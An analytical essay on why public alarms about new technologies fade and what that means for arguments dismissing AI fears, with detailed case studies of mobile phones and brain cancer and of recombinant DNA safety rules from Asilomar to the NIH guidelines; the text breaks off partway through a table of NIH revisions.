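# Why alarms about new technologies fade, and what that implies for fears about AI

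## The argument from past alarms and four explanations of why alarms fade

People have greeted many new technologies with alarm, meaning widespread public, expert or political worry that the technology will do serious harm. In many of the best-known cases, the alarm later faded. Press coverage thinned, campaigns closed and legislatures turned to other business. Writers optimistic about artificial intelligence (AI) often cite this record as a reason to expect today's alarm about it to prove mistaken.

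The argument from past alarms says that people have often raised alarms about new technologies, that those alarms faded and things turned out well, and that the alarm about AI will therefore prove mistaken too. A recent example is Rikki Schlott's *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, on 13 November 2026. Schlott grants that AI threatens to upend the way people live, work and think, but replies that history is a helpful guide because it shows technology making lives better.

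Several columnists made the same case in September 2026. In *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, Marie Boran (2026) recalls that newspapers in the 1940s described the first electronic computers as a monster that might soon take control. Boran also cites "grey goo" (a swarm of self-replicating nanomachines that Eric Drexler imagined in 1986), "Frankenfood", and the "bicycle face" that Victorians expected women cyclists to develop, and predicts that in 30 years someone will write a column about the Great AI Panic of the 2020s. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, finds the history of technology "littered with such apocalyptic warnings". In the Daily Press column *Free AI* (2026), John Stossel starts with the benefits of technology, writing that mobile phones and the internet made life easier and that AI may enrich it further. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had already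 made the argument in general terms in a 2023 essay for his firm, a16z, writing that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has sparked a moral panic.

Andreessen also holds that a moral panic is inherently irrational. Thierer (2013), in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, uses the related term "technopanic" for an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology, and treats the exaggeration of threats as its main component. Both terms imply that the worry was unfounded, but that has to be judged from the historical record. The word "alarm" leaves the question open. Andreessen partly concedes the point, accepting that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes and that a panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about.

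### Which past cases count

The argument from past alarms relies on a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will turn out. An insurer estimating a driver's chance of crashing can look at all drivers, drivers of the same age or drivers of the same model of car, and will probably get a different figure each time. The driver belongs to all of these groups, and the data don't show which one is right. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that some version of this difficulty affects all the main accounts of probability, not only the one that equates probability with frequency.

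AI also belongs to many groups. As a new technology that frightens newspaper readers, it belongs with the bicycle. But AI's own builders are among those raising the alarm, which Boran calls a genuinely new development and which was not true of the bicycle. Some fears about AI are forecasts of mass death, and such forecasts have a mixed record. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that plenty of them came true, and gives the Black Plague, the Second World War and AIDS as examples. He also lists dangers that people took seriously only after much of the damage was done, among them tobacco, lead in petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. To draw a general rule from the false alarms, someone would have to show that they are more common than the neglected dangers. Alexander doubts that anyone has done this or could.

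How the cases were chosen also matters. Andreessen and Pitcher both draw on Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old press alarms about new technologies. Such a collection is good evidence that foolish fears existed but poor evidence of how common they were, because someone went looking for them. Alexander makes the same point about any argument from examples, saying that a case from an unbiased survey of past worries would provide slight evidence, while a case an advocate handpicked provides almost none.

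Quillette's *The Fallacy of Techno-Optimism* (2019) attacked the archive with an analogy from finance. The models that forecast house prices before the 2008 mortgage crisis made no allowance for a collapse because their price data contained none. The analogy is a good reply to anyone who treats a run of good outcomes as proof that a bad one cannot happen. But the essay goes on to suggest that forecasters can count on almost nothing except surprises. That weakens its case, because if so, the past could not support a worried forecast either.

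Alexander similarly overstates his case when he compares the argument to reasoning that AI must be a fish because someone once wrongly denied that halibut are fish. Halibut have nothing to do with AI, but some past technologies may have turned out well for reasons that also apply to AI, and those cases would be evidence. Finding them requires knowing why each technology turned out well, and people who agree on what happened can still disagree about why. Fisher and Severini (2025) go further and argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the main disputes over whether artificial general intelligence will transform society are best understood as disputes about the history and future of technological change rather than about the machines themselves.

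### A faded alarm and an absent harm

The short form of the argument conflates two claims, that the alarm faded and that the harm did not come. Fading is a lasting fall in expressed worry, which a historian can trace through press coverage, polls, legislation and campaigning. Harm means deaths, illnesses, lost income or lost privacy, and tracing it takes different records. Newspaper archives can show that people once feared a technology and then stopped writing about it, but not whether their fears were right.

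Alexander was replying to a social media thread that gave coffee as a typical example of a baseless fear. Kings and queens had feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Alexander notes that organising in coffee houses did contribute to the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution. The alarm has faded even though what they feared happened, and most people today would not count it as a harm.

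People who make these two claims often add that opposition to a new technology does not succeed. *History suggests the AI backlash will fail*, published by the AI publication Transformer, recalls a Venetian named de Strata, who pleaded with the Doge to act against the printing press because he thought its cheap books were corrupting. The Doge ignored him. That outcome is relevant to whether today's critics will stop AI, but not to whether they are right about its effects.

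Some versions of the argument do rest on evidence about harm. Andreessen points out that in late 2019, after the outsourcing scare of the 2000s and the automation scare of the 2010s, the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before. That pattern may not fully carry over to AI, and totals can hide the people who lost out, but employment and wages are the right kind of evidence to look at.

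### Four explanations

Harmlessness means that the feared harm would not have come even if nobody had acted. A family hears tapping in the attic, fears a burglar, and finds a branch knocking against the roof. *Privacy Panic Cycle* (2015), from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, takes this view of privacy. It argues that dire warnings "routinely fail to materialize" and that the cycle repeats because memories fade. One of its examples, Google Glass, is weak evidence of harmlessness. Seven in ten consumers said that privacy concerns would keep them from using the head-mounted device, which Google later discontinued. ITIF presents this as damage done by the alarm, but Glass never reached a mass market, so it gives little evidence of what would have happened if millions had worn it. Grey goo is a similar case. According to Boran, the Royal Society looked into the scenario and concluded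 that it was too far in the future to concern regulators, so the alarm faded before anyone had built the machines.

The adaptation explanation is that the harm was real or likely, and that design changes, rules, law or new habits reduced it. Parents worry about a toddler on a steep staircase, fit a gate, and stop worrying. Huddleston (2026), in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, another Cato Institute piece, uses this explanation, saying that "we've found better solutions to the concerns" while letting technology progress. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* gives government more of the credit. It argues that most inventions did both good and harm, and that the policy response was a crucial factor in limiting the harm. Thierer would rather rely on learning, experiment, resilience and coping than on regulation. Thierer and the Brookings paper disagree about who should act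 and how early, but neither assumes that valid concerns will resolve themselves.

Habituation means that the harm continued but people stopped objecting, because it became familiar or their standards changed. For example, a couple move in beside a railway line, and after a year they sleep through trains that are as loud as ever. A reader commenting at Transformer coined the name "Ad Normalis fallacy" for arguments that overlook this. The reader writes that people accept an older innovation because it is normal to them, not because humanity ever decided it was a good idea. People born after it arrived have nothing to compare it with.

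The Center for Data Innovation drew up the "tech panic cycle", which Genetic Literacy Project's *Tech panic cycle* (2024) reprinted. In this cycle, the public grows familiar with a new tool and then sees that the alarmists exaggerated. That may be what happens, but familiarity would calm people just as much if the harm had continued undiminished, so we can't tell from their calm whether the alarm was exaggerated.

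The attention-shift explanation is that people started worrying about a newer technology before anyone had settled the question about the old one. Anthony Downs gave the classic account of drifting attention in 1972, when he described an "issue-attention cycle" in American politics. He wrote that public attention seldom stays on one domestic issue for long, "even if it involves a continuing problem of crucial importance to society" (reproduced in Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle*, 2018). *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) lists the stages: a period before the public notices the problem, alarmed discovery and enthusiasm for solving it, a growing sense of what a solution would cost, a gradual loss of interest, and a post-problem stage. Downs wrote that the issue ends up in "a twilight realm of lesser attention" (quoted by the political scientist Matthew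 Cahn).

In that sequence, interest can wane because the remedy looks expensive, even without a newer worry. For technology, there usually is a newer worry. In the words of the text at Genetic Literacy Project, "New panics crowd out the old." The psychologist Amy Orben has described a similar cycle in worries about young people and new media.

### How the explanations combine

Several of these explanations can apply to one case. Suppose a town objects to the smoke from a new factory. The owner fits a filter that removes half of it, residents stop noticing the other half, and the local paper moves on to plans for an airport. Adaptation explains part of the fading, and habituation and attention shift explain the rest. The remaining smoke is residual harm, the harm that continues after the alarm has faded.

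A column in the Lesotho Tribune gives a similar history of the telephone. Critics warned that it would kill letter-writing, help criminals coordinate at a distance and let employers reach workers at all hours. The columnist judges all of these criticisms correct but remains optimistic, because the benefits seem worth the harms. The columnist writes that society "debates, legislates, adapts, and eventually normalises". These examples also show why it helps to name the feared harm before explaining why the fear faded. Law can do something about criminals' use of the telephone, but people mostly just accepted the decline of letter-writing.

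Attention and adaptation can also happen at different times. Peters and Hogwood found that government organisations are busiest either when public concern peaks or immediately afterwards. An issue might therefore disappear from the newspapers just as agencies are working hardest on it. The sociologist Stanley Cohen, whom Thierer quotes, wrote in 1972 that some moral panics pass and survive only in folklore, while others leave lasting changes in law and social policy.

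### What each explanation predicts

We would expect different evidence under each of the four explanations. The table shows what we would expect in the simple case where only one applies.

| Explanation | Harm before and after the fading | Safeguards | Places that took no precautions | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Absent or very low throughout | May appear, but make no difference | No worse off than other places | Finds no effect, or one too small to matter |
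| Adaptation | Falls as safeguards arrive, or stays low because they came in time | Appear before or during the fading | More harm, or harm that lasts longer | Finds a real danger, and a drop that follows the safeguards |
| Habituation | Continues at much the same level | Few, weak or widely ignored | About as much harm as other places | Finds harm that people have stopped complaining about |
| Attention shift | Unsettled when worry moves on, with no change to explain the fading | May stall half-finished | No firm prediction, since the danger may or may not be real | Could go either way |

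Safeguards alone are weak evidence that a technology was dangerous, because people also guard against imaginary dangers. Places that took no precautions are far more useful for telling whether the technology was harmless or people adapted to it. If those places did as well as the ones that took precautions, the precautions were probably unnecessary. The clearest sign that attention shifted is that worry falls when a rival worry arrives, rather than when a study comes out or a law takes effect.

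Later measurement works best for harms that everyone counts in the same way, such as deaths, and less well where habituation has changed people's standards. If one generation considers a practice an invasion of privacy and the next does not, a researcher can measure how common the practice is, but someone still has to decide whose standard to apply.

### What would have happened if nobody had acted

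Harmlessness and adaptation are the hardest pair to separate, and much of the argument about AI depends on the difference. Let H₀ be the counterfactual harm, which would have occurred had nobody responded to the alarm, and H₁ the harm that did occur. The response prevented H₀ − H₁. Under harmlessness, both are close to zero, so the response prevented little or nothing. Under adaptation, H₀ is large and the response made H₁ smaller. Only H₁ can be observed, and it is close to zero both under harmlessness and where adaptation has worked well.

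Lists of false alarms tend to record H₁ and leave out H₀. Pitcher's favourite example is the Millennium Bug, the fear that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000, which he worked on in the Cabinet Office. "None of that happened because we were on top of it," he writes. If that is right, the Millennium Bug is a case of adaptation, even though it is listed among the alarms that proved groundless. The preparedness paradox is the usual name for cases where successful prevention makes a danger look as if it had never been real. Pitcher's hopes for AI also rest on adaptation, because he expects regulated free markets to keep it safe as they have kept nuclear power stations safe.

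The same thing happens in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, by James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Lewis calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. His examples include a magazine's announcement in 1964 that the world had entered an age of famine, and a pundit's forecast in 2019 that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people. Lewis contrasts that forecast with the 7 million deaths from Covid-19 over three years. But plant breeders and farmers raised crop yields enormously after 1964, and in 2020 governments closed schools and borders while laboratories developed vaccines. Lewis's figures do not show what would have happened without these responses. It would take separate evidence to work out how much the responses helped and how much the forecasters had simply been too gloomy. Lewis himself says that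 dismantling arsenals reduced the risk of nuclear war, the one technological danger he accepts as existential.

Once everyone has acted, no untouched group remains for comparison, and researchers must look for partial substitutes. They can study countries or firms that did little or acted late, and people who were exposed before the safeguards were in place. Sometimes a government relaxes a rule, and researchers can see whether the harm returns. Laboratory work may show whether the feared mechanism operates at all. All of these can mislead. A country that took no precautions may have used less of the technology, or may have benefited from repairs that others made and paid for. Regulators usually relax a rule only after evidence of safety has built up, so a relaxation that goes well does not show that the rule was pointless at the start. In most cases, the best researchers can hope for is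 several imperfect comparisons that support the same conclusion.

Seven cases allow such comparisons to varying degrees: mobile phones and brain cancer, recombinant DNA, the year 2000 computer problem, motor cars, leaded petrol, handheld cameras, and radio and comic books. They are useful because they contrast with one another, but they are not a random sample of past alarms, so they cannot show what share of faded alarms adaptation explains, for example, or how likely an alarm about a new technology is to be sound. The selection also leaves out alarms that never faded and dangers that nobody raised an alarm about in time, both of which a true frequency would have to include. The cases can show how each explanation looks in the historical evidence, which is necessary before asking, premise by premise, which explanation the optimist's argument needs.

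## Mobile phones and brain cancer

Of the seven cases, the fear that mobile phones cause brain cancer comes closest to a clear case of alarm over something harmless. Researchers have looked for the harm directly, using several independent methods, over a period when almost everyone began using mobile phones.

The fear reached a mass audience in January 1993, when David Reynard, a Florida widower, said on CNN's *Larry King Live* that a mobile phone had caused his wife's fatal brain tumour. Worry about electromagnetic fields was much older, and *Health risks of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields, and the World Health Organization's programme* (Elwood and Karipidis, 2026) traces it back to the first uses of these fields. Mobile phones were different because people held the transmitter against their heads. The main concern was glioma, a cancer of the brain's supporting cells that doctors can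 rarely cure. People also worried about two usually benign tumours, meningioma (in the membranes around the brain) and acoustic neuroma (on the nerve from the ear).

Physics made the fear doubtful from the start. Radiation such as X-rays damages DNA because a single photon has enough energy to knock an electron loose or break a chemical bond. A photon's energy is E = hf, where h is Planck's constant and f is the frequency. At 900 megahertz, a common frequency for early digital phones, that is about four millionths of an electronvolt, while breaking a typical bond takes a few electronvolts, roughly a million times as much. A stronger signal contains more photons, but each one still has too little energy to break a bond, and the main effect is to warm the tissue slightly. Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk*, add that nobody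 has established any other mechanism by which radio waves below international exposure limits could cause cancer. Still, asbestos and some hormones cause cancer without radiation, so an unknown biological mechanism remained possible, and researchers had to study people to find out whether phones caused cancer.

### What patients remembered

The largest such study was Interphone, which ran in 13 countries from 2000. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), coordinated it. In this case-control study, interviewers asked people with brain tumours, and similar people without them, about their past phone use. *First Combined Analysis from INTERPHONE Inconclusive* (Betts, 2010) reports that the project cost $24 million and that the first combined analysis covered 2,708 people with glioma.

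Oddly, regular phone users had an estimated risk of glioma 19% lower than that of other people (a relative risk of 0.81), but the tenth of users with the most call time, at least 1,640 hours in total, had a relative risk of 1.40 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.89). Spread over ten years, 1,640 hours is about 27 minutes a day.

Hardly anyone thinks phones protect against cancer. *Time trends in mobile phone use and glioma incidence among males* (Deltour, Poulsen and colleagues, 2022) attributes the low figure mostly to who agreed to take part. Healthy people who did not use mobile phones were especially likely to refuse, which left too many phone users in the comparison group. The high figure for heavy users may come from faulty memory. *Mobile Phones, Brain Tumors, and the Interphone Study* notes that ten people with tumours reported averaging more than 12 hours of calls a day, while nobody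 in the comparison group did. It also cites a validation study in which patients overestimated how much they had used phones in the distant past.

*The Controversy about a Possible Relationship between Mobile Phone Use and Cancer* defends the positive findings, arguing that most of the known errors would hide a risk rather than create one. It adds that patients had little reason to exaggerate their phone use, since only two of the 232 who gave views on the cause of their tumour named mobile phones. The first point is fair, because correcting only for the refusals would raise the 1.40. The second is weaker, because people can misremember their phone use without blaming the phone. Interphone's own researchers concluded that "biases and errors prevent a causal interpretation."

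Swedish case-control studies by Lennart Hardell, Michael Carlberg and colleagues found more consistent increases in risk, including a 40% increase 10 to 15 years after first use. But in one of these studies, risk rose about as much per 100 hours of calls on cordless home phones as on mobiles. Cordless phones transmit at a tenth to a hundredth of the power of early mobile phones, so if radio waves were responsible, cordless phones should have raised risk far less. Karipidis and colleagues think recall bias is a plausible explanation.

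In May 2011 an IARC working group classified radiofrequency fields as "possibly carcinogenic to humans", or Group 2B, largely because of Interphone and the Swedish studies. A minority of the panel did not think these findings were consistent. IARC (2024) describes the basis as "limited" evidence in humans for glioma and acoustic neuroma, which means that an association looks credible but chance, bias or confounding could explain it. IARC's groups rank how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer, not how much cancer it causes. Group 2B ranks below "probably carcinogenic" and "carcinogenic". The category is also broad. In June 2026 IARC placed three plasticisers in it based on animal and mechanistic evidence, although it judged the evidence in humans inadequate (IARC, 2026).

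### Studies that avoided the memory problem

Researchers in Denmark used telephone companies' records instead of interviews. *Risks for Central Nervous System Diseases among Mobile Phone Subscribers* describes how they took all 723,421 subscriptions from 1982 to 1995 and removed those they could not match to an individual adult, leaving 420,095 private subscribers. Men who had first subscribed at least ten years earlier had a relative risk of glioma of 1.04 (0.85 to 1.26).

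Hardell and Carlberg object in *Evaluation of Mobile Phone and Cordless Phone Use and Glioma Risk* that the supposedly unexposed group contained many phone users, including 200,507 corporate subscribers and everyone who subscribed after 1995. The corporate subscribers probably mattered little. They made up about 5% of the comparison group, so a true relative risk of 1.4 would still have been measured as about 1.37. The later subscribers are a bigger problem because they eventually included most of the country, although they had used phones for less time.

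The UK Million Women Study recorded phone use before anyone fell ill, so a diagnosis could not bias the answers. Of 776,156 women who answered in 2001, 3,268 developed brain tumours over the next 14 years, and the relative risk for phone users was 0.97 (0.90 to 1.04), according to a critical reanalysis from June 2026, *Interpretation of Epidemiological Studies*. *Interpretation of Epidemiological Studies* argues that the study would have missed an effect if phones made existing tumours grow faster and be diagnosed earlier. In its model, a substantial effect of this kind still produced a relative risk of 0.98. The criticism may be right, but faster growth should also raise tumour rates at each age across the population, which researchers can check.

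Karipidis and colleagues combined this evidence in a WHO-commissioned review of 63 articles with participants from 22 countries. For people who had ever used a mobile phone regularly, they estimated a relative risk of 1.01 for glioma (0.89 to 1.13), 0.92 for meningioma and 1.03 for acoustic neuroma. Among people who had started at least ten years earlier, the estimate for glioma was 1.13 (0.91 to 1.41), but results varied widely between studies. The average was 0.95 in studies the reviewers rated at low risk of bias and 1.63 in the rest. Leaving out one pooled analysis by Hardell and Carlberg lowered the 1.13 estimate to 0.97.

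The reviewers expressed "moderate certainty" that mobile phones do not increase the risk of these tumours. Studies of this type start at that grade, and the reviewers found no reason to lower it. There is less evidence on children, with three studies and an upper limit of 1.51. *The Systematic Review on RF-EMF Exposure and Cancer by Karipidis et al*, a comment by Frank, Moskowitz and colleagues with Hardell among its signatories, alleges serious flaws in the review. Much depends on how the reviewers graded the studies, but the next kind of evidence does not rely on those grades.

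### What flat tumour rates can rule out

If phones caused many brain tumours, national cancer registries should show a rise. If a share p of the population has used phones long enough to be at risk, and phones multiply their risk by R, the national rate is multiplied by 1 + p(R − 1). With p at 0.9 and R at 1.5, the rate rises by 45%. This test doesn't depend on people remembering their phone use or agreeing to take part in a study.

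Deltour and colleagues studied 18,232 gliomas among men aged 40 to 69 in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. Mobile phone use in their data rose from under 5% before 1987 to 95% in 2016. Among men aged 40 to 59, the glioma rate rose by 0.1% a year between 1979 and 2016, or about 4% in total. Among men in their sixties, it rose by 0.6% a year, or about 25% in total. But that increase was steady, and an earlier Nordic study had found that the slow rise in glioma began well before mobile phones. Better diagnosis probably explains some of the increase.

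They then calculated how many cases there should have been under different assumptions about the size of the effect and the delay before it appeared. The table shows which relative risks are inconsistent with the observed rates, assuming that phones affect all users.

| Delay between first use and added risk | Ruled out, men aged 40–59 | Ruled out, men aged 60–69 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | Above 1.08 | 1.4 or more |
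| 15 years | 1.2 or more | 2 or more |
| 20 years | 1.5 or more | 2.5 or more |

The limits are looser for longer delays because fewer men had been using phones for that long by 2016. They are also looser for the older men, whose glioma rates were already rising and whose past phone use was harder to estimate. A small effect is therefore still possible, but even an 8% increase among men aged 40 to 59 would mean less than one extra glioma a year per 100,000 men.

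An effect confined to a small minority is also hard to detect. If phones raised the risk by half in only a tenth of users, the national rate would rise by about 5%, which this method could miss. A risk confined to heavy users would be easier to detect, because they are no longer a small group. By 2016 between a third and a half of the younger men had probably passed Interphone's 1,640 hours, and Deltour and colleagues found that a relative risk of 1.3 or more in such users did not fit the observed rates. Deltour and Joachim Schüz were more cautious in a report for Germany's radiation protection office, BfS (2022), which covered a wider age range. According to Microwave News' *IARC on BTs in Nordic Countries*, they considered an increased risk in the heaviest tenth of users still "plausible".

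Other countries show a similar pattern. Little, Rajaraman and colleagues (2012), in *Mobile phone use and glioma risk*, found that American rates contradicted the Swedish risk estimates but were still compatible at that point with Interphone's smaller one. *Trends in Malignant and Benign Brain Tumor Incidence and Mobile Phone Use* extends the American record to 2021 and shows that brain cancer rates stayed stable while phone use rose sharply. Karipidis and colleagues examined 13 such studies from 12 countries and found their results consistent.

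*Increasing Rates of Brain Tumours in the Swedish National Inpatient Register* objects that population figures are weaker evidence than case-control studies because they contain no information about individuals' phone use. That is often true, since many things change in a country at once. In this case, though, phone use went from rare to nearly universal within about two decades, and ionizing radiation is the only strong known risk factor for these tumours. For a large effect of phones to stay hidden, some unknown cause of glioma would have had to decline at the same time, by about the same amount, in every country studied.

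### New evidence and a possible re-evaluation

The strongest evidence for a link now comes from animals. A US National Toxicology Program project costing over $30 million found "clear evidence" that radiofrequency radiation can cause cancer in rats. A WHO-funded review, *Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer in laboratory animal studies*, rated the evidence for glioma in male rats as high certainty. It also noted that, without a known mechanism, it is unclear which measure of dose to use when extrapolating to people. In January 2026 a Japanese team that had partly repeated the American experiment reported no reproducible effect on cancer in male rats, according to Microwave News (2026). The rat results are a reason for more research, but they can't outweigh the human data on whether ordinary phone use has caused many tumours.

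The 2011 classification still stands, but an IARC advisory group has recommended a new evaluation of radio waves with high priority. According to EMF-Portal, a research database, the group proposed the second half of the 2025–2029 period and cited new evidence on cancer in both humans and animals. The review may not happen, since IARC can take on only a small proportion of the agents its advisers recommend. Its July 2026 newsletter lists meetings on cannabis smoking and, in October 2027, on lead and cadmium, but none on radio waves.

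### Whether safeguards prevented the harm

Adaptation could also explain the flat rates, if early phones were dangerous and engineers fixed the problem in time. International limits cap how much radio energy a phone may deposit in the head. During calls, phones on third- and fourth-generation networks emit on average a tenth to a hundredth as much power as first- and second-generation phones did.

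If weaker handsets prevented harm, the people who used the early phones should have been harmed. The Danish subscribers signed up between 1982 and 1995, when only the older, stronger phones were available, and the men among them had no clear excess of glioma after ten years or more. Deltour and colleagues also tested a scenario in which only people who had already accumulated 1,640 hours of phone use by 2003 were at risk. A relative risk above 1.5 did not fit the rates among men aged 40 to 59. A smaller risk would fit, so weaker handsets may have prevented a little harm, but there is no sign that they prevented much.

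The effect of the exposure limits is harder to assess, because no large population has used phones without them. Regulators set the limits to prevent heating, which radio waves do cause at high enough power. The evidence that phones are harmless therefore applies to phones of roughly the strength people have used, not to stronger transmitters held against the head.

### When people stopped worrying

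Most people did not wait for this evidence. Mobile phone use in the Nordic countries rose most steeply in the mid-1990s, when the alarm was only a few years old. Interphone's combined results came out in 2010 and the WHO-commissioned review in 2024, by which time there were more mobile subscriptions than people in the world. Some people surely bought a phone but still worried and used an earpiece. Even so, the spread of phones before the evidence came out suggests that convenience and familiarity did more than epidemiology to calm people. People also grew used to leaded petrol, which was harmful, so this kind of calm is weak evidence of safety.

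The worry has not disappeared. Some of it moved to the masts of newer networks, and in September 2026 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., opened an inquiry into phone radiation to "identify gaps in our knowledge". According to IFLScience's *As RFK Jr. Opens Inquiry On Disputed Health Effects Of Cellphone Radiation* (2026), the inquiry is unlikely to add much to existing studies. The alarm has revived after three decades of mostly reassuring results on brain tumours in people, which is further evidence that public worry about phones does not closely follow the research.

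## Recombinant DNA and the relaxing of its safety rules

In the 1970s, molecular biologists raised an alarm about their own new technique, recombinant DNA. They postponed the experiments that worried them most and eased the restrictions as they learned more. By contrast, most people bought a mobile phone long before anyone had good evidence on whether phones cause brain cancer.

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. Talbot (1983), in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, describes the usual method. An enzyme cuts open a plasmid, a small loop of bacterial DNA, and cuts the DNA of another organism into fragments. When a researcher mixes the two, some plasmids close again with a foreign fragment inside. The researcher puts these plasmids into bacteria, which copy the fragment every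 time they divide. Foreign DNA makes up less than a thousandth of the total DNA, but if the added gene is active, the bacteria may produce a useful protein such as human insulin.

### What the scientists feared

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to use a monkey virus called SV40 to carry bacterial genes into animal cells. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and it had contaminated some batches of polio vaccine. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack worried about what would happen if tumour-virus genes got into *Escherichia coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, which also lives in the human gut. He later spoke of a "pre-Hiroshima condition", according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Berg held off. Time's *Doomsday* reports that he was "really shocked" to learn two years later that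 other scientists were planning the same type of experiment.

In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues, including James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, published the letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* in *Science*. They asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. *E. coli* can swap genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease, so the new DNA might spread widely.

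The letter described all this as "potential rather than demonstrated risk". It asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to set up a committee to oversee experiments measuring the hazards. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that everyone observed the moratorium.

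### From Asilomar to the NIH guidelines

The pause lasted about seven months. From 24 to 27 February 1975, 155 people, 21 of them journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end it. The *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, describes "virtually unanimous" support for the principle that every experiment needed adequate containment. There was more disagreement in the discussion than that suggests. Watson, who had signed the letter, called for the moratorium to end without the detailed restrictions that one working group wanted. He was one of four or five people who voted against the organisers' statement in the final show of hands.

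That statement, published as *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), said that most work should resume with safeguards matched to the estimated risk. Protection should be "greater at the beginning" and change as scientists learned more. The participants expected that many of the hazards might prove less serious or less likely than they suspected, so they planned from the start to relax the safeguards. They still wanted to defer some experiments, including the cloning of toxin genes and of DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

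In the summer of 1976, NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines, which it acknowledged were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations (NIH, 1976). The guidelines prohibited some experiments and assigned the rest a level of physical containment from P1 to P4. P1 was an ordinary microbiology laboratory, and P3 required air to flow inwards through the whole laboratory. In a P4 laboratory, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets.

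The guidelines also set three levels of biological containment, an idea that the biologist Sydney Brenner had championed at Asilomar. The aim was to use bacteria that would die if they escaped. EK1 meant K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had grown for decades and that rarely colonises the human gut. EK2 meant a K-12 strain so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, researchers had to confirm the weakness by feeding the bacteria to animals.

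Publishing the guidelines did not calm the public. When Harvard planned recombinant DNA work in 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing. Among the scientists who spoke, Maxine Singer and Mark Ptashne defended the research, and Jonathan King, George Wald and Ruth Hubbard criticised it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Engineering the Genes*. The council called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and appointed a review board of local citizens. As Talbot recounts, its members included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating oil business, and none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended letting the work proceed under the NIH guidelines with a few added restrictions. The council agreed in February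 1977.

### The polyoma tests

Biologists could build the kind of organism they feared and give it to animals. Looking for harm among the public, as epidemiologists did with phones, would have meant waiting for an accident. NIH scientists led by Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe chose polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents and that nobody had linked to human disease. If bacteria carrying polyoma DNA could infect mice, the fear about tumour viruses would look much more plausible.

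The alarm that had prompted this test also delayed it. In May 1977 lawyers for an infant living in Frederick, Maryland, sued to stop the work at nearby Fort Detrick. The parties agreed to wait for an environmental impact statement, which became final that November. In 1978 a federal judge, John Lewis Smith, refused an injunction in *Mack v. Califano*, noting that the team would use self-destructing EK2 bacteria inside a P4 laboratory.

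The team also needed to know how infectious polyoma DNA was without any bacteria. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) found in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* that injecting a billionth of a gram or less was typically enough to infect a mouse, although the bare DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at causing infection than the whole virus. Mice that swallowed millionths of a gram, at least about a thousand times as much, did not become infected. This was reassuring because the main worry was about bacteria in the gut.

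The main results appeared in Science in March 1979. The team had inserted the complete set of polyoma genes into plasmids and into lambda, a virus that infects bacteria, and grown both in weakened K-12. They fed the bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the polyoma DNA did not infect the mice by either route. Polyoma DNA normally forms a closed circle, and a copy with bacterial DNA spliced into it cannot easily close up again. Two copies joined end to end could form a complete circle, and injecting lambda particles that carried them did infect some mice, though far less readily than polyoma virus itself.

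So the feared mechanism was possible, but only in unusual conditions, and the virus's genes were much less dangerous in bacteria than in the virus itself. In Nature that December, however, Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued that the experiments had not settled the question of safety. Stuart Levy tested the supposedly disabled bacteria in people and found that they survived at higher levels than predicted. This undermined one of the assurances that the judge had accepted, but it did not show that the surviving bacteria could make anyone ill.

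The historian Susan Wright argues that politics influenced the design of the risk tests. Grist quotes a scientist at a planning meeting who said that using known pathogens would take them "politically in the wrong direction even though scientifically it does make more sense". This is a good reason not to generalise from the tests, because an experiment with a weak strain provides little evidence about a dangerous one. Grist also alleges that the weakened bacteria gave some animals tumours and that the results never appeared in a major journal. The claim about publication seems to be wrong, since the team published its tumour tests in hamsters in Science in September 1979.

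### How NIH relaxed the rules

*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for the US Congress, lists the main revisions. The sequence below draws on it and on Talbot's account.

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments, exemption for those with the least potential hazard, and a procedure for further changes |
| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for many experiments with K-12, the host in about 80% of studies |
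| November 1980 | Lower containment for more types of host cell, and changes to what researchers had to report |
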